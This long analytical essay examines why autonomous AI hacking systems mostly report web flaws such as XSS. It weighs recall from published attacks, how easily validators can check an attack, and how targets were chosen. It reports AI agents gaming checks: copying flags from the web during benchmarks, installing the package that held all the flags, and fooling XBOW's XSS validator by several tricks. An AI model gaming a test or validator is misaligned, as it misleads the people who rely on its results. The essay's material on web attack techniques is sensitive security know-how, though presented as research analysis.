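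Ji and colleagues then tested how much of this five models already knew. GPT-4o answered 88% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 83% of those about the web, its weakest category. The web was also the weakest category for three of the other four models. The researchers suggest that web hacking is harder to learn because it relies on tools and on knowledge scattered across text, images and video. The web questions may also have been harder, since students who took the same test scored lower on them than they did overall. GPT-4o led the students by about 24 points both on web questions and overall. Although these models date from 2024 or earlier, they belong to the generation just before the systems that became known through HackerOne, and they show no special knowledge of the web.

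### Recall, familiarity and reasoning

"Learning from published attacks" can mean two quite different things, and neither is the same as working out an attack from scratch.

A model might recall the solution to a particular exercise, which would help it with published labs and old contests but not with a bank's private website. Recall would help on a real site mainly when the site runs widely used software with a known, unpatched flaw.

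A model might instead have learned a family of attacks. Training on thousands of accounts of XSS would teach it where to look for the flaw, which inputs to try and how filters usually fail. It could then find an XSS flaw in the invented shop's reviews, although nobody has written about that shop. If models learn this way, they should succeed on unseen sites, but mostly with well-documented types of flaws. They should also tend to try standard attacks where they don't apply. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in Irregular's exercise when it tried SQL injection on a site whose weakness was its guessable cookies.

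Reasoning about a new flaw means understanding what a program does and noticing how it can go wrong, even if no published technique applies. A system that relied mainly on reasoning should do about equally well on any software it can read and test, and should find unusual logic flaws as well as it finds XSS.

The flaws that hackbots reported on HackerOne were in live sites, and most had no published solution for a model to recall. But 78% of the valid reports were XSS, one of the most thoroughly documented types of flaw. Familiarity with the type of flaw fits these results better than recall of specific solutions alone or reasoning alone.

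*Cyber-Zero* provides the most direct evidence that models can gain familiarity from published attacks. Zhuo and colleagues started with 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges from 543 contests. They had no working versions of the challenges, so they used two copies of a language model to simulate each one. The first played a contestant without the solution. The second had the write-up and played the computer, generating plausible output for each command and occasionally giving a hint. The researchers kept the sessions that ended with the correct flag and trained other models on them.

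After training, the largest of the main models solved 33.4% of challenges on average, up from 22.0%. The training material excluded write-ups from the contests used in the tests, so the model could not have improved by memorizing those answers. Training on a wider variety of challenges also helped. On one set of tests, a medium-sized model scored 60.4% before training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the challenges and 73.6% after training on all of them.

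Some of the improvement came from better behavior, such as coping with messy output and not getting stuck. More importantly, only 24 of the 323 test challenges involved the web. The experiment shows that models can learn to attack from write-ups, but not that they learn more about web attacks than about other kinds.

Models can also know a technique without being able to apply it. GPT-4o's score fell from 88% to 51% when Ji and colleagues asked the same questions without the multiple-choice options. They then built a system with better tools that looked up relevant write-ups during a challenge. It solved 73 of 100 challenges from a beginners' contest, up from 39.

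A model may benefit from published attacks that were never in its training data. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 recent flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Most of the flaws became public after its training ended. Pwnii describes how bug hunters now share instruction files that an agent can load when needed, including files for finding insecure direct object references (IDORs) and testing APIs.

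### Tests of recall

If models mostly recalled solutions, they should do much worse on challenges with no published solutions. *CTFusion* tests this with live contests. Lee and colleagues entered GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two scaffolds, in five contests in July and August 2025. They ran the same combinations of model and scaffold on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a widely used collection from contests between 2017 and 2023. Each combination had up to three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each.

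On average, the models solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones, and all six combinations did worse in the live contests. Many solutions to the old challenges were online before the models' training ended, so the models may well have seen some of them.

The live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime, a site that tracks contests, gives each one a weight that is a rough guide to difficulty. The live contests averaged 39.6 and the old ones 31.6. The live percentages are also based on small counts, between 9 and 17 solved challenges per combination. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and say they cannot separate contamination from difficulty.

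One experiment tested the effect of recall by instructing two models not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 of 360 (13.6%) to 35 of 360 (9.7%). This is weak evidence, because a model can't reliably ignore what it learned in training. The instruction also told the model to use only its own reasoning, which might have discouraged it from using general knowledge of attacks. Some of the difference could also be due to chance.

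In another experiment, the researchers let one scaffold search the web. Its score on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. The agent copied a flag from a website or other outside source in 63 of them and followed a published solution in the other eight. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

The survey by He and colleagues misreports these results. It describes the 71 cases as memorization and says that success dropped by 29% once the researchers excluded them. In those cases, the agents found the answers online during the test, which is not memorization. The 29% is the relative drop in the separate experiment with the added instruction, where success fell by 3.9 percentage points. *CTFusion* is good evidence that old benchmarks overstate ability, but it doesn't measure how much models remember.

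Milner, Shao and colleagues tried to measure this more directly in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) by tracing where each flag came from. They ran six much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. For each of the 1,435 attempts, their software found where the flag first appeared in the record and checked whether the model had attacked the target before then. Two language models from different companies judged the steps. Security researchers rechecked 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the model had found the flag without an attack.

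The models recovered 1,056 flags.

| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, without running anything | 115 | 10.9% |
| The flag was exposed, so no attack was necessary | 151 | 14.3% |
| It recalled the flag or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Only nine of the 17 flags in the fourth row came from memory. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyze, wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and gave the correct flag. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target of another challenge, so it found the organizers' solution online and took the flag from there.

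So exposed flags were a much bigger problem for these benchmarks than recalled ones. But the method detects recalled flags and not recalled solutions, so a model that remembered every step of a write-up and carried them out would be counted as making a genuine attack. Recall could therefore account for more than nine successes, and 72.9% is an upper limit on the share that the models achieved with attacks they worked out themselves.

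XBOW's early results also count against recall as the main explanation. Its system did better on the newly commissioned challenges than on the published exercises. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a system that depended on remembered solutions should have done much worse on the new ones.

### Two practice labs

A single run on a public lab can't show whether a model worked out an attack or recalled it. In Pwnii's trial of Codex for the bug bounty platform YesWeHack, the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited flaws in two PortSwigger labs within minutes. Pwnii chose labs in "mystery" mode, which hides a lab's title and description, and forbade the model to decode a hidden statement of the objective on the page. Despite these precautions, the model could still have recalled the answers from its training.

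The XSS run looks much like ordinary investigation. The model first wasted time looking for login and administrator pages, because the prompt asked for administrator access and the site had none. It then read the page's code and noticed a script that accepted messages from any other website and barely checked their contents. Its first attack was too complicated and failed, so it tried a simpler one and confirmed that the site had marked the lab as solved. A model with perfect recall of the solution would not have needed these detours.

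The login lab is harder to interpret. The site gave each user a signed token as proof of identity. The model first tried a token with no signature, which the site rejected. It then made the site check the signature against an empty file instead of the secret key, which gave it administrator access. This is the standard trick for the lab, and Pwnii says that the model may have turned to it quickly through pattern recognition as much as discovery. The model may have remembered this particular lab, or it may have known the trick from general accounts of token attacks, and only general knowledge of the trick would help much on another site.

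An earlier YesWeHack trial used the same XSS lab with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude found the flaw and prepared the attack, but couldn't deliver it until a person stepped in, because it hadn't followed a redirect. Even if Claude remembered the solution, that was not enough to complete the lab without help. A better test would alter the lab so that the published solution no longer worked, or use challenges that have no public solution.

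### New flaws and other kinds of software

Adam Kues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a WordPress flaw that nobody had reported, which is strong evidence against the view that models succeed by recalling published attacks. The model could not have memorized the attack, and Kues had told it not to look for hints online.

The model could still have drawn on familiar techniques. The attack began with SQL injection, which textbooks have explained for decades. In his account for Searchlight Cyber, Kues calls this part fairly straightforward to understand, but he calls the steps from there to full control of the site "completely absurd". Familiarity may explain how the model recognized the SQL injection flaw, but it explains the later steps poorly.

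New training methods also reduce the need for human examples. According to He et al., systems that practice on challenges and receive a reward for each flag they capture can discover strategies absent from human demonstrations. Many of these challenges still come from published contests, so the public record still matters as a source of exercises, though not of solutions.

Another objection is that specialists have also published detailed accounts of browser attacks for years, and models have become good at those as well. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* reports that GPT-5.4 produced verified demonstrations of 39 out of 103 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Such a demonstration may only crash the program, which is easier than taking control of it. The result is still a considerable achievement on memory corruption, which the earlier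 models in Meta's report had struggled with.

If a large public literature explains success against websites, it should also explain success against browsers, since browser attacks have a large literature too. It then can't explain why success against websites came first, unless the literature on web attacks is much larger or much easier to learn from. AI companies rarely disclose their training data in enough detail to compare the two, and nothing in the contest archives suggests that material on web attacks is more plentiful.

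Defenders of the view can reply that it explains which flaws models can exploit first in every area. Models would begin with the types of flaw that people have described most often and only later manage those that are peculiar to one program. On websites, they would exploit XSS and SQL injection before logic flaws. Ji and colleagues found a similar order across contest topics. GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of open questions from the easiest challenges, but only about 45% of those from the hardest.

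This is a reasonable reply, but well-documented flaws also tend to be common and simple, and either trait would produce much the same order. IDORs are common, simple and very well documented. If documentation were enough, autonomous systems should have reported a great many of them in 2025, yet the public record contains very few. A model can learn from a published guide to try the neighboring order number, but it must still work out whether the customer was allowed to see the page that comes back.

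## The view that web attacks are easy to check

Autonomous systems may do well against websites because a machine can check many web attacks without understanding the site. A cross-site scripting (XSS) attack, for example, is much easier to check than an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), because the machine only has to detect whether the script ran in a browser.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW, has made this case most directly. When programmers in a June 2025 Hacker News thread, copied by frontpage, worried that AI would flood them with worthless bug reports, he replied that all of XBOW's reports came with executable proof, and that "exploits serve as hard evidence that the LLM can't fake". A model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, but convincing writing won't extract a secret from a server. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug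 hunter on HackerOne* reports that Dolan-Gavitt attributes XBOW's success to checking its findings with ordinary software instead of language models.

Security researchers use the term "oracle" for a mechanical test of whether an attack worked. XBOW's validators have included programs that apply an oracle and language models that assess the evidence.

### What an oracle adds to a search

A model's reports can be unreliable even when it runs its own tests. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference, describes an agent that tried to confirm a flaw by reading the server's password file. A quoting mistake in its command made it read the password file on its own machine instead.

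Such mistakes matter a lot because flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt compares the problem to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who have the disease but also flags 9,999 healthy people, so only about 1% of those who test positive are ill.

The same arithmetic applies to flaws. Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidate flaws, of which 5% are real. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

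| Check before submission | Real flaws submitted | False reports submitted | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| A lenient validator that passes 90% of real flaws and 20% of false ones | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| A strict validator that passes 90% of real flaws and 2% of false ones | 45 | 19 | 70% |

The strict validator rejects five real flaws but removes 931 false reports. The share of submitted reports that are real depends mostly on how many false candidates it passes. Passing all 50 real flaws would raise that share only from 70% to 72%, whereas halving the rate at which it passes false candidates would raise it to 83%. Even with a strict validator, most submitted reports are false when real flaws are very rare. If five of the 1,000 candidates were real flaws, only about 18% of the submitted reports would be real.

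Elastic, a software company, says a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical bug bounty report. At that rate, the unfiltered reports in the example would take 500 to 1,000 hours to read, and the strictly filtered ones 32 to 64 hours.

A reliable validator also lets an agent make any number of attempts without creating more work for people, according to Thinkst's abstract of the talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025). XBOW used this approach on web applications from Docker Hub, a site where developers share ready-to-run software, attacking each one 100 times for each of several types of flaw. It reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more issues waiting. By then, the hardest step to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them reports.

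An oracle can also guide a search in progress. In the tests that Carlini and colleagues describe, Claude ran each program to test its guesses about flaws. *AutoEG* (2026) measures the value of such feedback in a system that writes attacks for known flaws in web software. The system writes a small function to trigger the flaw, then tests and improves it. Without this testing and improvement, its success rate fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. That effect is moderate, and the benefit could be quite different in a search for unknown flaws.

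A third possible use of oracles is in training. Some models earn a reward for finding a flag, which is a very simple oracle. XBOW says it used the HackerOne campaign to collect records of its system's work "to reinforce our models", but it doesn't say whether its validators supplied the reward. But a flag works equally well in a challenge about a compiled program, so this use gives web attacks no obvious advantage.

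### What happens without a validator

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) tested a hacking system with and without its validator. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and attacked a practice web shop with many deliberate flaws, 10 times with the validator and 10 times without it. Moutesidis chose the statistical tests before the first run. Another model judged the reports without being told which runs had used the validator.

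In the median run, 47% of the reports were real with the validator and 35% without it. The system found 25% of the flaws on a fixed list with the validator and 20% without it, but this difference could easily be chance. The validator therefore improved the accuracy of the reports more clearly than the number of flaws found, which is unsurprising because it runs after the search.

This validator was a model that read the evidence, and more than half of the reports it let through were still false. A second experiment of 40 runs separated the validator's effect from that of the fixed rules that handled its verdicts and the severity of each flaw. The rules alone stopped no false reports. Unlike an oracle, though, they never repeated an attack to see whether it worked, so their failure isn't evidence against Dolan-Gavitt's preference for ordinary software.

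In the second experiment, the system with both parts switched on lost 5 of the 81 findings that the judge considered real. It lost a genuine account takeover because the software had blacked out part of the evidence that the validator needed to quote. All these figures depend on a judge from the same family of models as the system, and a human check is still pending.

### Checking the four flaws in the shop

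For the shop's reviews, the validator opens the product page in a headless browser, which is controlled by software and has no visible window. The attacker's test script contains a command to display a certain message. The validator checks that the message appears and comes from the shop's own address. This check requires no help from the shop and no information about what it sells.

Dolan-Gavitt lists two other flaws that software can check this way on a live site. They are cache poisoning and open redirects, in which a link to a trusted site sends the visitor to an address the attacker chose. He recommends these validators for bug bounties, where a tester usually can't change anything on the server in advance.

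Even the XSS validator took several attempts to get right, because models found ways to pass it without finding a flaw. At first it did not check the type of address it was opening, so an agent submitted an address that was itself a script. Later, XBOW accidentally left one of the browser's security rules switched off, and a model used the gap to rewrite the browser's history. A third trick worked because the validator accepted a message in the browser's log as proof. XBOW's *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, a podcast page, calls validation one of the hardest problems in AI security. XSS is easier to check than other flaws, but a model can still fake an exploit if the validator itself is flawed.

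For SQL injection in the search box, testers who control the shop's database can put a long random secret in it beforehand. If the agent returns the secret, which it could hardly have guessed, the attack worked. On a live site, the validator can instead have the agent supply two requests, one that makes the database wait one second and one that makes it wait five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time. A server can be slow for other reasons, and Dolan-Gavitt expects somewhat more false reports from such checks.

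Checking the IDOR on the order page requires at least two accounts. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, built such checks for 46 real access-control flaws. To detect unauthorized reading, they placed a random marker in the victim's data and searched for that exact marker in the response to the attacker. They checked the database for unauthorized changes, because the response often doesn't show them. Some older tools compare responses and report a flaw when the responses are similar enough, which produces many errors.

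A marker proves that one customer saw another's data, but not that the application should have prevented it. Liu and colleagues define an access-control flaw as a request that the intended policy denies but the code allows. Software can observe what the code allows, but it usually can't look up the intended policy, because developers rarely write it down. Duarte and colleagues point out that code that lets any user open any invoice would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. A person would immediately assume that the shop's orders are private, but would find it harder to say who should see a gift order, or whether a warehouse manager should see orders from another branch.

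Abuse of the discount code is harder still to check, because the attack exposes no secret. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that planted secrets work for flaws that let someone see what they shouldn't. A validator for the discount could count how often each customer has received it and raise an alarm the second time. This is trivial to program, but only someone who knows that the shop meant to offer the discount once per customer can set the limit.

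An oracle also doesn't show whether a site's owner will care about a flaw. XBOW's reports passed its validators and then a human review, yet 245 of them were classified as informative or not applicable. In the Hacker News thread, one critic asked how many candidates XBOW's staff had rejected before submission. XBOW's account of the campaign doesn't give the number, so readers can't tell how much of the filtering the validators did.

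### Attempts to build oracles for access control and logic

The most direct solution is to have developers state the rules. *Anota* (2025) presents a system in which developers add short notes to their code about what the application should permit. The system then monitors the running program for violations while a fuzzer tries huge numbers of varied inputs. This combination rediscovered 43 known flaws and found 22 new ones in popular open-source projects. Even a conventional tool can find logic flaws once the intended rules are stated. But someone has to write the notes for each application, and an outsider in a bug bounty program can't do that.

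Other researchers try to infer the rules from the application. *BACFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that monitors the commands an application sends to its database. If the tester changes an identifier in a request and the new value appears in a command, the application may have acted on an object without checking who owned it. The tool can raise false alarms. In one shop program, it changed an unrelated value to 0 and then to 1, and raised an alarm both times because a command for deleting items from a cart happened to contain those numbers. In a discussion forum, it reported unauthorized access to a topic that the user was allowed to change.

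Duarte and colleagues use a model to infer the rules from source code. Their system, ABSENTIA, first lists every address the application accepts. For each one, it works out what the code should guarantee, such as that only an invoice's owner can read it, and looks for a request that would break the guarantee. It found 19 of 30 known access-control flaws, while an agent using the same model without this procedure found three. But the inferred rules did not reliably filter out false findings. When another model checked all of ABSENTIA's findings, it confirmed only 51% of them.

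*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) shows why a model's judgment can be a poor filter here. In one business program, users can delete access tokens, which let other software log in on their behalf. Before deleting a token, the code checks whether the user has permission. But it describes the token using the requester's identity, so the check always passes, and any user who learns the identifier of someone else's token can delete it. When the researchers asked a model to find flaws in the code, it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check.

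The FLINT system divides the work between a model and conventional software. The model lists each place where a request reaches stored data and may label a check as protecting that data. The software then traces where the values in the check came from, and accepts the label only if the check connects the user making the request with the specific data requested. FLINT flagged 85.2% of vulnerable code samples, compared with 46.7% for the same model on its own. It also found 112 previously unknown flaws in open-source applications.

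FLINT doesn't need a separate policy for each application because it relies on one general rule that if a user chooses an object by its identifier, something must establish that the user may access it. The rule covers many IDORs. It doesn't suit links that are meant to be shared, which the researchers exclude, and it doesn't cover how often a customer may use a discount. FLINT also needs the source code, which XBOW didn't have for most live sites on HackerOne.

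*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate oracles for logic flaws are possible, at least for flaws that people already understand. The researchers built oracles for 132 known flaws, including many in access control. For each flaw, they wrote down who must not do what to which object, and people checked this description against the original report and repair. The oracle then looked for the forbidden effect in the application's stored data, responses or other actions. One flaw let an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator. The server's reply was the same as for a legitimate request, so the oracle compared the user who made the request with the owner of the new token. The researchers reviewed every attempt by the agents they tested and found no oracle errors.

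A system searching for an unknown flaw doesn't have such a description, and the tests suggest that this is a serious handicap. The best agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts within limits of 20 minutes and $5. Across all six agents, the most common cause of failure, at 35%, was not working out which users should be barred from which actions. Another 14% of failures came from misjudging results. One agent took a status code of 200 for success although the page displayed a message that the user was unauthorized. A good validator could have caught many of these misjudgments, but 72% of the failed attempts ended without a proposed attack for it to check.

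Companies that receive bug reports face the same difficulty. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that assesses the company's reports from HackerOne, which numbered more than 1,390 in the first half of 2026. The system rejects about 70% of them without trying to reproduce the attack. On 764 reports with known outcomes, it agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time, but access control remained the hardest category. On a sample of 300 reports, the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 52% to 68% as engineers added rules about what Elastic's products are supposed to do. For example, some of the products contact other servers by design, which a model can misclassify as a flaw without such a rule.

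People still do some of this checking in more general systems too. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that generates proofs that a flaw is exploitable, but its developers review the oracles and test environments by hand.

### Memory corruption has an even better oracle

If ease of checking were the main reason for success, autonomous systems should have succeeded most often against browsers and operating systems. Developers can build a C or C++ program with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks on memory use and stops the program when it reads or writes where it shouldn't. These checks work without any information about the program's purpose and don't require a second account or a planted secret.

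Carlini and colleagues give four reasons, roughly in order of importance, for concentrating on memory corruption when they tested Mythos Preview. First, critical software is often written in C and C++. Second, specialists have examined this software so often that the remaining flaws are hard to find, which makes it a good test. Third, memory corruption is particularly easy to verify. Fourth, the team had a lot of experience with it. Ease of checking therefore drew Anthropic's researchers toward memory corruption, not toward the web.

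The results support their confidence in the oracle. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, and every one was real. Carlini and colleagues say that, thanks to the same tool, they also had no false reports from FFmpeg, a widely used video program. By comparison, about 28% of XBOW's decided reports on HackerOne were judged informative or not applicable. The comparison is unfair to XBOW, whose reports covered live sites with many different rules, but it doesn't suggest that web flaws are easier to check.

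A defender of the view could reply that AddressSanitizer confirms a flaw but doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it. One of the FFmpeg flaws lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could turn it into a working exploit. Opus 4.6 exploited the Firefox flaws it had found only twice in several hundred attempts. But when a headless browser runs the test script on the shop's page, the attack has already worked. A system can therefore confirm a suspected XSS flaw and report it after a single test, which it can run on a live site without a special copy of the software.

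Easy checking is an advantage for XSS, particularly in bug bounties. But memory corruption exploits can be checked mechanically too. Anthropic grades crashes on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program, so researchers can measure partial progress as well as success. Mythos Preview exploited the same Firefox flaws far more often than Opus 4.6. Good tests for memory corruption already existed, so the improvement came from a better model. Those tests also existed when the models in Meta's report did badly at exploiting compiled programs.

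Carlini and colleagues put XSS and SQL injection in the same broad group as memory corruption. They contrast this group with logic flaws, where they can no longer validate findings almost perfectly. Mythos Preview still found many logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password, so flaws can be found even when they are hard to check. But web applications contain both flaws that are easy to check and flaws that are hard to check. This difference may help explain why XSS made up 78% of valid hackbot reports while IDORs were so scarce. It is much less useful for explaining why attacks would succeed more often against websites as a whole than against browsers.

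Ease of checking also doesn't fully explain why some web flaws are reported more often than others. In XBOW's Docker Hub search, successful SQL injection was very easy to confirm, because the testers planted a secret in the database of each application that used one. Yet XSS made up 52% of the flaws that XBOW reported and SQL injection less than 1%. In the Hacker News thread, Dolan-Gavitt gave a simpler reason for the many XSS reports, saying that XSS is "a really common vulnerability".

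## The view that the choice of targets creates the pattern

Dolan-Gavitt's remark that XSS is common suggests that the choice of targets, rather than skill, may explain the pattern. People mostly pointed autonomous systems at websites, so the systems mostly found flaws in websites. If XSS is also the most common flaw on websites, it will make up a large part of the reports. A system equally good at attacking every kind of software could still produce a record much like the real one.

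The choice of targets explains very well why the bounty record contains so little besides web flaws. It may also explain the large share of XSS, depending on which flaws the systems looked for, but their developers have said little about that.

### What bug bounties offer

A tester can reach a website from anywhere, without installing a program or buying a device, and can send similar requests to thousands of sites. Bounty programs offer many websites to test. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), 96% of the researchers it surveyed test web applications, while 14% test desktop software. When a rival platform, YesWeHack (2026), asked 245 of its hackers what they were comfortable testing, 98% chose web applications and only 9% chose desktop software or other compiled programs. YesWeHack adds that its platform has relatively few opportunities to test desktop software.

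These surveys describe what people test, which is only a rough guide to what the programs list. The flaws that people report show the same emphasis on the web. None of the 13 entries in HackerOne's table of leading flaw types is a form of memory corruption. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which ranks types of flaw in public records of all kinds of software, has three forms of memory corruption in its top eight. Human hackers on HackerOne therefore also report mostly web flaws, but this does not show that people are unable to attack browsers.

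Human preferences also leave some websites relatively neglected. In YesWeHack's survey, 51% of hackers cared about high bounties when choosing a program and 42% about recently added targets, but only 13% favored long-established targets. HackerOne studied 68 cases in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%. In the next 12 weeks, 73% of the programs received fewer valid reports than in the 12 weeks before, and the average drop was 22%. HackerOne attributes the drop to lower pay, but it describes no comparison group, and some of the drop might have happened anyway because hackers lose interest in older programs.

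In the Hacker News thread that frontpage copied, the co-founder of a testing company argued that many easy flaws remain in unpaid vulnerability disclosure programs because nobody can make a living from them. Another commenter found that Walt Disney had accepted 22 of the 24 XBOW reports it had closed, while AT&T had accepted only 3 of 43. Others said that Disney pays no bounties while AT&T pays up to $5,000, but also that AT&T's program covers fewer sites and excludes more kinds of flaw. Those restrictions could explain AT&T's lower acceptance rate even without competition from skilled rivals. Two companies are too few to test the co-founder's argument, but most of XBOW's triaged reports did come from disclosure programs.

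### How XBOW picked its targets

HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of potential targets, too many for a startup to test. XBOW therefore collected the web domains that programs allowed outsiders to test, searched for further subdomains, and gave each site a score. The score reflected the technologies a site used, how many endpoints the system could reach, whether the site had a login form, and whether a firewall filtered out suspicious requests. XBOW also compared the sites' content and screenshots to avoid wasting effort on near-identical copies.

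XBOW ranked sites to get the best return on its investment. It says it needed this ranking even when it "focused on specific vulnerability classes", so it sometimes chose types of flaw as well as sites. It doesn't say which types, or how much weight it gave each signal. The sites it tested were therefore far from a random sample, and it is impossible to work out how many IDORs the system had a chance to find.

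XBOW's choice of sites may have inflated the XSS count in another way. According to Dolan-Gavitt's comments in the thread, the flaw XBOW found in GlobalProtect, a widely used product, was an XSS flaw. XBOW could have reported it to several programs, but it doesn't say how many such reports it sent. If, for example, 200 of the roughly 437 valid XSS reports from hackbots described this one flaw, counting it only once would reduce the XSS share from 78% to 66%, which would still leave XSS well ahead.

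### The arithmetic of a bounty record

The number of accepted reports of any type of flaw is the product of four quantities:

accepted reports = flaws present × share searched × detection rate × share of reports accepted as new

The flaws present are all the flaws of that type in the programs that the system could have tested. The share searched is the proportion of these for which the system reached the right page and tried the right type of attack. The detection rate is the proportion of the searched-for flaws that it found. The last term excludes duplicates and reports that the program rejected.

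With invented numbers, a system that is equally good at finding all flaws can produce HackerOne's 78%.

| | XSS | All other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 900 | 300 |
| Share searched | 100% | 85% |
| Detection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share accepted as new | 100% | 100% |
| Accepted reports | 90 | 25.5 |

XSS makes up 90 of the 115.5 accepted reports, or 78%. (The half report is an average over many such searches.)

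A system that is much better at finding XSS than other flaws can produce the same percentage. Suppose there are 600 XSS flaws and 600 others, the system searches for all of them, and programs accept every report. If it finds 39% of the XSS flaws and 11% of the others, 234 of its 300 reports will be XSS, again 78%.

The percentage alone can't distinguish between these two systems. It shows only that the product of the four terms was about 3.5 times as large for XSS as for everything else. Finding out how much of that difference comes from the detection rate requires estimating the other three terms.

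### How common XSS is

The invented example assumes three XSS flaws for every flaw of another type. HackerOne's report allows a rough check of this ratio. It covers 84,900 valid reports from July 2024 to June 2025, nearly all of them from people. The table shows some of the main types of flaw. The last column divides the total rewards for each type by the number of valid reports, including those that earned nothing.

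| Type of flaw | Valid reports | Share of all reports | Change in a year | Reward per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | 13,197 | 15.5% | −14% | $635 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | 10.3% | +18% | $1,001 |
| Information disclosure | 8,013 | 9.4% | −2% | $584 |
| IDOR | 6,016 | 7.1% | +29% | $1,265 |
| Business logic errors | 2,001 | 2.4% | +19% | $1,131 |
| SQL injection | 1,213 | 1.4% | −23% | $1,074 |
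| Code injection | 1,043 | 1.2% | −1% | $1,645 |
| Server-side request forgery | 822 | 1.0% | about 0 | $1,851 |

XSS is common, as Dolan-Gavitt said, and it tops HackerOne's table, but improper access control and IDORs together account for 17% of reports, slightly more than XSS. XSS makes up about 15% of the flaws that people reported, or one for every 5.6 flaws of other kinds. Hackbots reported 3.5 XSS flaws for each flaw of another kind, so relative to other flaws, XSS was about 20 times as frequent in their reports as in people's.

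People also choose their targets, and an IDOR earns them about twice as much as an XSS flaw on average, so their reports may not reflect the flaws that exist. If they did, the number of XSS flaws would explain very little of the hackbots' record. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague says that 68% of researchers in the company's 2026 survey report that AI has pushed them toward more complex flaws with higher bounties. Sprague also expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings. These changes would leave more XSS flaws for hackbots to find, especially in programs that don't pay. Still, a twofold difference in pay seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold difference in what people and hackbots report.

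HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* shows people shifting away from XSS. IDOR reports rose by 116% over five years, while XSS reports hardly grew. Part of the recent growth in access-control reports may come from reclassification, since HackerOne notes that a neighboring category, improper authorization, shrank as researchers and its own staff classified such flaws more precisely.

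XSS is more prominent in public records. MITRE's ranking, which accounts for both frequency and severity, puts XSS first and SQL injection second. The entry closest to an IDOR is 24th. MITRE compiled the list from 39,080 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Access-control flaws are more common than the 24th place suggests, because MITRE divides them among several entries. One of these, missing authorization, rose from ninth to fourth in a year. The records also mostly concern software that many organizations install, so an IDOR in one company's own website often won't appear in them, even though a bounty program would pay for such a flaw.

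### Which flaws the systems looked for

The share searched could account for much of the difference between people and hackbots. Most of the flaws that XBOW named are technical, meaning that a server or browser mishandles some input. HackerOne's table contains four such types (XSS, SQL injection, code injection and server-side request forgery), with 16,275 reports in total. XSS makes up 81% of these.

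That is very close to 78%. If hackbots had searched only for these four types and been equally good at finding each, with no special talent for XSS, their reports would still have contained about as much XSS as they did.

The close match is partly luck. HackerOne's table omits some technical flaws that XBOW found, such as path traversal and cache poisoning, and including them would lower the share of XSS. XBOW also reported information disclosure, and adding that category lowers the share to 54%. Even so, the expected share of XSS is about 15% for a system that searches for everything people report, and between 54% and 81% for one that searches mainly for technical flaws. This is the best argument for the view, because the choice of flaw types alone could produce most of the pattern.

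It is much harder to tell whether hackbots ignored access-control flaws or looked for them and failed. Confirming an IDOR usually requires two accounts, and an autonomous system may not be able to register on every site. Sites where it has no account reduce the share of targets it searches for IDORs, but they aren't evidence of how well it would find them if it could log in. XBOW counted login forms when it scored its targets, but its write-up of the campaign doesn't include how often the system logged in.

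The last term in the formula, the share of reports accepted as new, was probably lower for XSS than for other flaws, because many people and ordinary scanners look for XSS and a report of it is more likely to be a duplicate. Duplicates made up about 23% of XBOW's decided reports, compared with 12% of all reports on YesWeHack, which considers its own rate exceptionally low. Neither company breaks its duplicates down by type of flaw. If XSS reports were duplicates more often than other reports, XSS made up an even larger share of what hackbots found than of what programs accepted, and the other terms in the formula must account for that larger share.

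### The same choice elsewhere

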